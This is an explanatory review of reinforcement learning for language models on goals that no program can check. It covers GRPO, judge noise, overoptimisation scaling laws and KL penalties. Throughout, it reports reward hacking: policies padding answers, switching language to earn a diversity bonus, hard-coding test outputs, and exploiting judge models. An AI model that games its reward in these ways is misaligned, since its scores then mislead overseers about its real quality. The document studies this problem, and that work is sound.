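# Does reinforcement learning stay stable when no program can check the answer, and what evidence would show it?

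## What it means to train on a goal that no program can check

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, once the model has learned from a large body of text and can follow instructions. Its clearest successes since 2024 have come in mathematics and programming, where a short program can score the output by comparing a final number with the known result or running the code against a set of tests.

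For most of what people ask of a language model, no program can check the answer. Someone has to judge whether medical advice is sound, whether a story is good, or whether a research report answers the question. Human experts are too slow to score every response during training, so developers use a substitute, usually another model, which makes mistakes. How long a model keeps improving under an imperfect reward, and how to tell when it has stopped, are open empirical questions.

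The policy is the language model being trained, and the starting model is the policy before reinforcement learning. A verifiable reward is a reward that a program computes by checking the answer. A non-verifiable objective is a goal that no program can check, so quality has to be judged.

### The training loop

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, boils training with verifiable rewards down to a short cycle: sample several answers to several questions, nudge the model towards the correct ones, and go round again over the same data. A common way to carry this out, with any kind of reward, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round goes like this:

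1. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt. It picks each word partly at random, according to its own probabilities, so the responses differ. DeepSeekMath drew 64 per question; for the later DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides, gives a figure of 16.
2. A scoring procedure gives each response a number.
3. The algorithm compares each number with the group's average. The result is the response's advantage, positive for a response above the average and negative for one below it.
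4. The algorithm changes the model's weights so that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an above-average response becomes a little more probable, and every token in a below-average response a little less.
5. The changed policy writes the next batch.

Only the scoring step involves the content of a response. Every later step is arithmetic on the scores, so training can teach the model only what those scores capture about good advice or good prose.

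An older algorithm, PPO, needed a second model, typically of similar size to the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and uses the group average instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation. It keeps two brakes. One is clipping: once a token's probability has moved by more than a set proportion within a round, pushing it further in the same direction earns nothing. The other is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model:

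KL = average of log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model)

The average is over responses that the policy writes, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical models have a KL divergence of 0. At 1 nat, a typical response has become about 2.7 times as probable as it was at the start of training. DeepSeekMath used a penalty of 0.04 per unit of divergence. In the iterative version of its method, each round starts by resetting the comparison model to the current policy, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total. Some recent recipes omit the penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics with a rule-based checker.

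### Where the reward comes from

Lambert compares two prompts. For the first, which is to find the sum of all primes below 20, a program extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For the second, which is to explain opportunity cost, a scorer has to weigh clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness without a definitive answer for comparison.

When no program can check the answer, developers have several substitutes. A reward model is trained on preference data, which record which of two responses someone preferred, to give any response a single score. A judge is a language model prompted to grade responses, with or without written criteria (some papers call it a verifier). A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and usually a judge marks each criterion as met or not met. Some systems use the approval of human users. Others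 sample several answers from the model being trained and count the answer that most samples share as correct. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (2026), which looks for a way to train without a model as checker in fields like healthcare and law, lists three problems with using one: training comes to depend on a strong checker, the checker is open to reward hacking, and it takes up memory throughout the run.

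Reward hacking means gaining reward without gaining the quality that the reward was meant to measure. Describing it requires two scores. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises. The reference score, which many papers call the gold score, is a better measure that is not used in training. On a non-verifiable objective, the reference score is also a judgement, for example by physicians or a stronger judge, so "gold" overstates its reliability.

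Verifiable rewards are also proxies, though they track the goal more closely. In Lambert's example, a coding task asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers and tests it on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A function that only hard-codes those three results would earn full marks. Lambert says models are robust to this kind of exploit in mathematics and code, which is why most developers use no reward model there, but that robustness depends on the quality of the tests.

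Verifiability comes in degrees. The easiest case to check is a sum with a known result. Even among tasks a program can check, Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes coding tasks that come with their own tests from competition problems that can be checked only because someone has the answer key. A written proof is harder to check. A trained mathematician can go through it line by line, but matching the last line against a key establishes very little. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang et al., 2025) sorts its training data into verifiable mathematics, a semi-verifiable mixture and unverifiable proofs, and ordinary checking can use only part of that data. Medical advice combines facts one can look up, such as a dose, with choices about what to emphasize or omit, and its consequences may not appear for months. Competent readers of a story disagree about whether it is good.

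Some tasks are hard to place on this scale because people can recognise good work when they look back at it but couldn't have written the scoring rule beforehand. Will Brown of the company Prime Intellect starts from such tasks in a talk written up by AI Engineer (2026). How checkable a task looks also depends on who is attempting it. The LessWrong post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models spanning three years. The earliest attempts were so far off that a check would have had nothing to grade, so the task would have looked unverifiable at the time.

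### Three meanings of "stable"

Claims of "stable" training can refer to at least three properties, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Optimisation stability means that the training process does not break down. Gradients (the computed changes to the weights) stay moderate, the policy does not change abruptly, and its outputs keep some variety. Failures can be large enough to spot without an expert panel. In one run reported in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains language models to recommend items, KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps.

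Quality stability means that the reference score does not fall while the proxy reward rises. Overoptimisation is the stage when it does fall, and the turning point is when the reference score peaks. Simulated experiments have traced the reference score through its full rise and fall.

Stability on other tasks means that training does not make the model worse at them. Lambert recalls that some models trained on mathematics and code before 2024's reasoning models gained those skills but performed worse overall, and he credits Tülu 3, an open model, with avoiding this tradeoff. The rewards in those cases were largely verifiable, so the problem is not limited to judged goals.

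A run can pass the optimisation test and fail the quality test because the usual gauges of its health don't measure quality. Gradient size, KL divergence, variety and the reward curve all come from the policy and the proxy reward. Suppose a judge gives slightly higher marks to longer answers. Every group contains longer and shorter responses, and lengthening an answer is easy, so the optimisation works well and the reward climbs smoothly while the answers fill up with padding.

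*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a small case of reward hacking. The researchers wanted varied solutions to competition mathematics problems, so they multiplied the reward for quality by a bonus for word sequences that no other response in the group contained. The policy often earned the bonus by switching language or commenting on how hard the problem was. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for plain GRPO and 14.3% for the starting model, so the hack reduced the gain but did not eliminate it. The researchers could measure the shortfall because they had an answer key, and they could explain it by reading the outputs. In a story-writing run, which has no answer key, they could only have read the outputs.

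The results of the two tests also diverge in the other direction. The same researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with GRPO on a reward model's scores alone. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, rose from 31.9% to 48.7%, but the number of meaningfully different answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, fell from 5.28 to 2.08. GPT-4o picked the winners, so the measured gain in quality also depends on a model's judgment. The loss of variety matters because GRPO gets its training signal from differences within a group of answers.

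### What GRPO does with scores near the ceiling

In its original form, GRPO computes the advantage of a response as

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. For example, a judge might give each response in two groups of four a score out of ten.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
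|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.75 | 3.03 | −1.75 (three times), 5.25 | −0.58 (three times), 1.73 |
| 8.9, 8.9, 8.9, 9.0 | 8.925 | 0.043 | −0.025 (three times), 0.075 | −0.58 (three times), 1.73 |

The advantages are identical because the second row's scores are the first row's divided by 70 and shifted up, and the formula removes differences in both scale and shift. Software that divides by n − 1 instead of n when it computes the standard deviation gives −0.5 and 1.5 for both rows. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the conventions on which the estimate depends. In the first group, the judge scored one response far above the rest. In the second, the scores differ by only a tenth of a point, which a judge might well assign differently on another reading, yet the policy gets the same push.

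With a checker that returns only 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation does little harm. In a group of eight answers with both successes and failures, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 (one success or one failure) and 0.5 (an even split). *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* calculates that dividing can therefore change one group's weight relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.51. If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change. Graded scores have no minimum nonzero standard deviation, so dividing can magnify small differences. In that paper's setting, where the reward can be the share of people who named an item, an item that one person in 40 named can earn the same advantage as an item that all 40 named. A judge's scores for eight equally good answers will also rarely tie exactly, so the policy still changes even when no answer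 is better than another.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* models each reward as true quality plus random error. The variance of the scores (the square of the standard deviation) is then roughly the variance of true quality plus the variance of the error. Dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation gives every group the same weight, however much of its variance is error. If the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.05 points, it accounts for less than a thousandth of the variance when true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, but half when that figure is also 0.05. As a successful run continues, the answers get better and more alike while the judge's error stays the same, so error makes up a growing share of the variance.

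A judge's errors can also reverse the sign of an update, so that training discourages a better-than-average response or reinforces a worse-than-average one. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how often GRPO gives the right sign to a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group mean, assuming the judge's errors are normally distributed. In a large group, this works out to about 84% of the time when the errors are as widely spread as true quality, and about 60% when they are spread four times as widely. Skipping the division by the group's standard deviation doesn't correct the wrong signs. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) notes that this division, which many implementations still do by default, keeps every sign and changes only how much each group counts, giving the most weight to groups whose scores vary least.

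Random errors in the judge's scores push the model in different directions from one group to the next, so they largely cancel over thousands of updates, though they still cause some aimless drift. Suppose instead that the judge reliably gives a tenth of a point more to the answer with the warmer closing paragraph. When scores are near the maximum, that tenth may be the only difference left, and GRPO gives it full weight every time because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Because consistent biases like this don't cancel, they are more likely than random errors to lead to reward hacking under GRPO.

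In the Llama experiment, leaving out the division raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%. It also raised the creative-writing score on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 61.1% to 68.1%, with margins of error of about three to four points. Variety recovered only slightly, from 2.08 to 2.28 distinct answers. With right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, the change made little difference, as the formula predicts. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports a related effect in models that forecast events. With the division, the stated probabilities got progressively worse, mostly through overconfidence, but the share of correct top picks stayed about level, so tracking that share alone would not have revealed the problem.

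There is still a case for keeping the division. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without it, hard questions with only a few correct answers count for less, and the model may learn most from those. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* found that scaling by group helped its 2-billion-parameter model, and treats its 40-to-1 example as a worst case. The division seems to suit reliable rewards and to cause problems when a noisy judge's scores are close together. The direct evidence here for judged quality comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, with another model picking the winners.

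### Two expectations

Researchers disagree about how far training of this kind can go. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives the best-known statement of one view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He proposes as a law that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He defines verifiability by five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions by how good they are. He therefore expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to verify than at others.

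His examples range from easy to hard to check. A sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes a sentence to propose but would take years to test. He points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that nearly all popular ones are easy to check. But he acknowledges that a benchmark that was hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore shows that AI does well on checkable tasks, but provides little evidence about the rest.

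Wei's list of five properties is more useful than the slogan. A judge model has three of them, since it answers in seconds, runs in parallel and grades on a scale. It cannot provide agreement about what is good, or scores that closely track quality. Taken literally, the law predicts that training on judged goals will be harder but doesn't rule it out.

Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, thinks such models can succeed even where success is poorly defined. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a Latent Space podcast interview, he says he is surprised that established researchers still doubt this. His "existence proof" is OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes long reports. No easily checked metric exists for the best possible report, yet people like the product. When pressed on whether users can tell a good report from one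 that merely looks good, he says his impression is that they can. He also adds the condition that models will improve in domains "where there is a measure of success", even if that measure is hard to define or subjective.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes training tasks that ranged from questions with known answers, which a machine can check, to open-ended tasks with rubrics. A reasoning model graded both. Some of the skill in the finished reports may therefore come from the checkable questions, since both kinds of task require searching well and reading carefully. Developers of open systems in that period often trained only on short factual questions and relied on the skill carrying over. Popularity and a researcher's impression are also a weak reference score. Deep Research is good evidence that training on both kinds of task can produce a system that writes useful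 reports, but much weaker evidence about what rubric rewards do by themselves over a long run.

There is a similar disagreement about proofs. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* attributes OpenAI's gold-medal-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad to general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal proof-checking software. A forum comment, *But since when are math proofs, or competitive programming, considered good examples*, objects that the method may have worked only because proofs are actually easy to verify, in which case the result is no evidence that the method would work for novels.

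People still held both views in 2026. In an interview, Yann Dubois of OpenAI described reasoning work as moving from verifiable rewards to "messy user utility", judging by the chapter list in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is confident about most future progress, but he made an exception in a February interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Stellar Moments, a site that summarises interviews, he said that any fundamental gap between what models can do and how they perform in the world would most likely appear in tasks such as planning a Mars mission, making a basic scientific discovery or writing a great novel. A Mars mission also lacks a timely reference score, because its outcome arrives years after training has finished, too late to show where the turning point was.

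## A learned reward model tested against a simulated truth

Finding a turning point requires measuring quality at many stages of training. Neighbouring stages differ only slightly, so each measurement takes many comparisons, which are very expensive to get from human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), then at OpenAI, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges and defining its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on preference labels it generated, optimised language models against the smaller models, and tracked scores from both the large and small reward models. Researchers were still using this design in 2026.

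### The simulated experiment

The gold model, which played the truth, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier work on training models to follow instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Most runs used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters that had already learned from human demonstrations. The experiment had four steps:

1. The policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt.
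2. The gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring response counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which served only for testing.
3. Each proxy learned to predict those preferences.
4. An optimisation method pushed up the policy's proxy score, and the gold model scored the results without influencing them.

Gao and colleagues tried two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling does not change the policy's weights. It samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for 10 responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

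With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. This pattern is clear only in an average over many prompts, because scores on a single prompt vary a lot. For example, one prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55 on the gold model.

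### Deriving the turning point

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve if one plots it against d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the starting model's score to zero, so R is the gain:

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's flaws pull it back. Both are fitted to the data separately for each method, and the logarithm is natural. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold when d is very small.

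At the turning point the slope is zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak therefore lies at

d* = e^(α/β − 1)

and putting this back into the curve gives a gain of βd* at the peak. The gain is back to zero when log d = α/β, which is e (about 2.72) times as far out as the peak. As KL divergence is the square of d, the KL divergence at that point is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

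With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the peak lies at d = e^1.5 = 4.48, or about 20 nats:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 20.1 (peak) | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 |
| 148.4 | 12.18 | 0 |
| 200 | 14.14 | −0.84 |

More than half of the gain comes in the first nat. The curve is very flat around its peak, and the gain stays within about 5% of its maximum between 10 and 35 nats. Stopping a little early or late therefore loses little of the gain, but the flatness also makes it hard to tell from a noisy reference score that the peak has passed.

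The decline is slow in nats but faster in training time. Without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. On this curve, a run that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain by about step 2,700.

The peak is also very sensitive to β, because the ratio α/β appears in an exponent. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 nats and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1. A small error in estimating β from the early part of a run would produce a large error in the predicted peak.

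For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where the slope α − 2βd is zero, and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. This curve has stronger support than the one for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose its form after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they chose the form after seeing all the data and checked only that a curve fitted to the early part also matched the later part.

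### Why the score falls

Larger proxies delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size and β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training on 8,000 different ones improved it a lot.

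The larger policy did not overoptimise sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better score and gained less than the 1.2-billion one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. They compared only two sizes, both tiny by current standards.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain a fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Among responses that beat the average proxy score by some amount, the expected advantage in true quality is that amount multiplied by

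variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every point of proxy gain is real, and the real gain never turns negative however hard one optimises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to a different failure. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, for example, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it far beyond the range where it helped. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

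Retraining the reward model on fresh data should delay this kind of failure. Gao and colleagues calculated that, on their assumptions, retraining at k equally spaced points during optimization would change the gain to d(α − β log d + β log k). The peak would then be k times as high and occur at k times the value of d. They did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail when k is large.

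### How far the simulation carries over

The experiment compares a small reward model with a larger "gold" model, so it leaves out the gap between the gold model and what people actually want. The gold model and its proxies also shared an architecture, so they may share errors that a human judge would not. Gao and colleagues thought the policies of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which is one reason they advised caution in extrapolating their curves.

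Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, applied the design to creative writing, with a gold judge of 32 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion. They trained the gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories labeled by readers' votes, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. In one run, with a policy and a proxy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy's gold rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. The 79% agreement was measured on stories that people wrote. Nobody knows how well the gold judge rates stories from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a similar model, and Raychev and colleagues don't claim that it rates them reliably.

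The hump also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) covers Direct Preference Optimization and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three adjust the policy directly from preference pairs. The researchers trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human ones. As they loosened the limit on KL divergence, the win rate rose and then fell. With loose limits, the best results came within the first quarter of one pass through the data. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO, however, showed little or no decline.

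These methods can go wrong because preference pairs cover a tiny share of all possible responses. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the dataset contains one person who preferred A to B and another who preferred B to A. A policy that splits evenly between A and B fits these data perfectly, but so does a policy that always writes C, which nobody has rated.

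Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The results across methods therefore give good support for a gain that rises and then falls, but not for an exact formula. The whole gain is gone at four times the peak's KL divergence under the quadratic in d, and at over seven times under Gao and colleagues' curve.

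### How much gain the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published in September, propose one. They model each possible response as having a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of these responses relevant, and the developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses. They prove that any policy within K nats of a starting model that knows nothing about quality gains at most

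σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

This formula combines two limits. The limit from K follows from the fact that shifting the mean of a normal distribution by δ produces a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²) nats, so K nats allow a shift of at most σ√(2K). This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves, where the gain grows roughly in proportion to d.

M limits the achievable quality because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one gives average quality. At best, the developer can pick the best of about 2pM candidates, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

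More data therefore raises the ceiling slowly. With p = 1, a thousand comparisons limit the gain to 3.9σ and a million limit it to 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data adds less than 40%. The data limit meets the KL limit at 7.6 nats for a thousand comparisons and at 14.5 nats for a million. Moving further from the starting model cannot raise the ceiling, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Developers can't use these figures as budgets for reinforcement learning, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments it used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

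The bound limits the gain in quality but doesn't predict a fall. To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that scores each response by its expected quality given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy never lowers expected quality. Overoptimisation occurs because real reward models fall short of that ideal, and the theory doesn't describe how they fall short.

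Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3 as the truth, or "gold" scores, and trained proxy models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drawn from 1,000 user prompts with 300 comparisons each. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach at any strength of optimisation.

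For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain across ten dataset sizes, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. These results rule out fast growth, but they aren't enough to tell √log M from log M for this proxy. For the two larger proxies, the predicted form, √log M, fit significantly better than log M when the labels were free of noise. When Aouad and colleagues added noise, so that about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, the fits got slightly worse, and log M fit marginally better than √log M for the smallest proxy.

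Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and policy tilting instead of a full reinforcement learning run. Policy tilting takes a fixed pool of the starting model's responses and gives more weight to those with high proxy scores. This approximates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, but it can only choose among responses the starting model has already written. Reinforcement learning can gradually lead a policy to responses that the starting model would almost never produce, where the proxy has had the least data to learn from. The measured peaks are also optimistic because finding each one required the gold score, and a developer who has only the proxy would not know where to stop. Aouad and colleagues list policy training and human preferences as the next things to test.

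### The case for and against a KL penalty

Developers commonly try to limit overoptimisation with a KL penalty, which lowers the proxy reward by λ times the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The reward model learned from responses similar to the starting model's, so its scores should stay accurate if the policy stays close to that model.

Gao and colleagues tested several strengths of the KL penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score but raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two. The penalty affected the gold score only by making the run settle at a smaller KL divergence, much like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, which they mostly left at their defaults.

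A rough calculation shows that the benefit of stopping early depends on where training stops. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. If it rises by one point per unit of d, penalised training maximises d − λd² and settles at d = 1/(2λ). On the curve in the table above, a λ of 0.1 stops the policy at 25 nats, close to the peak. A λ of 0.04 stops it at 156 nats, where the policy is slightly worse than the starting model. Choosing between these values of λ requires knowing where the peak is, which the proxy score doesn't show.

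The KL penalty looks better in comparisons of finished models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a small GPT-4.1 model to judge policies trained against learned reward models. Without restraint, reinforcement learning usually improved only modestly on the starting model, while a well-tuned KL penalty, the paper reports, "works decently well". This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result. If an unrestrained run goes past its peak, anything that stops it sooner will leave a better final model, even if the penalty never improves quality at a given distance from the starting model. Gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients instead, did better in most cases, especially with weaker reward models. A KL penalty may help less when the judge is a language model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable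 LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that no penalty strength it tested stopped policies from hacking a judge that scored without reasoning.

A KL penalty can also hold back a run that was going well. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies training in which the checking program accepts some wrong answers along with the right ones. The ideal policy under a KL penalty makes all accepted answers more likely by the same factor, so the ratio of right to wrong answers among them stays the same as in the starting model. In one setting, training with a negligible penalty shifted that ratio towards right answers, and raising the penalty to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

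Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail completely in principle. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being good once people aim at it.) They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x, and light-tailed otherwise. If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at a KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero, yet their true quality is no better than that model's.

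Such a policy behaves like the starting model nearly all the time but very occasionally writes a response whose reward is far too high. Suppose one response in 1,000 is worth at least 1,000 points, which adds at least a point to the average reward. If the starting model exceeds x points with probability 1/x³, a heavy tail, it writes such responses once in a billion times. Raising that to once in 1,000 adds only about 0.013 nats of KL divergence from the starting model. Getting the extra point from responses worth 100,000 points, written once in 100,000 times, adds about 0.0002 nats. With a light tail such as e^(−x), the extra point adds about 1 nat in both cases, because the logarithm of the probability falls in proportion to the reward.

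This shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, which would still allow real improvement. The result applies only if the reward has no effective ceiling. A judge's score out of ten is capped, so it has no heavy tail, although a policy can still hack it.

Reward models may avoid this failure in practice. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two reward models, a small one based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences that Starling would give extreme rewards. Writing the best one they found 1% of the time would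 require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and they measured the whole reward because nobody can observe its error separately.

Light tails alone do not guarantee that a KL penalty will keep true quality from falling. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the error and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the error depends on quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open models they measured.

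They give an example in which optimisation achieves nothing even though the error averages zero at every level of quality. True quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of responses within one standard deviation of the average. Because these errors vary more widely than quality itself, the highest proxy scores go almost entirely to near-average responses with large positive errors. As selection favours higher and higher proxy scores, the average quality of the selected responses returns to 0, the average before selection, even though every distribution involved is light-tailed.

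## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better model

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models trained better policies, and developers commonly say that this kind of training depends entirely on the reward model's quality. Quality usually means accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the better response higher. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are or which responses the errors involve, and both affect training.

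### What the benchmarks measure

The simplest benchmark item is a prompt with two responses, one known to be better. The reward model scores each response separately and gets the item right if the better one scores higher, so guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder by pairing one correct response with three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, exact instructions and staying on topic, plus a sixth category in which prompts have many right answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, a reward model should score both red and green above any wrong answer, without scoring one much higher than the other. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, and the best reached 84.1.

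The responses in such a benchmark come from many different models, whereas in training the reward model scores only what the policy writes. Most items also test only the order of the scores, so a reward model that scores the right answer a hundredth of a point higher does as well as one that scores it five points higher.

### When the scores are too close together

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the second gap. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the responses a policy would write to one prompt. For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four responses, and two reward models score them out of ten:

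| True quality | Careful model | Rough model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 7 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Reward variance | 0.0125 | 6.5 |

The simplest kind of policy has a separate adjustable number for each response. Its quality at first rises at a rate proportional to the covariance between score and quality. The covariance is 0.125 for the careful model and 2.25 for the rough one, so quality at first rises 18 times as fast under the rough model. But the rough model scores the third response highest, so a long run with it would settle on that response, at a quality of 3, while a run with the careful model would eventually reach 4.

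Multiplying the careful model's scores by 20 would also fix the problem, which is why Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them. On that shared scale, low variance means that a reward model's widest score differences involve responses the policy rarely writes, such as gibberish and expert answers, while the ordinary ones in between get similar scores. They prove that the time needed for a given gain is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this minimum tenfold, however accurate the reward model is.

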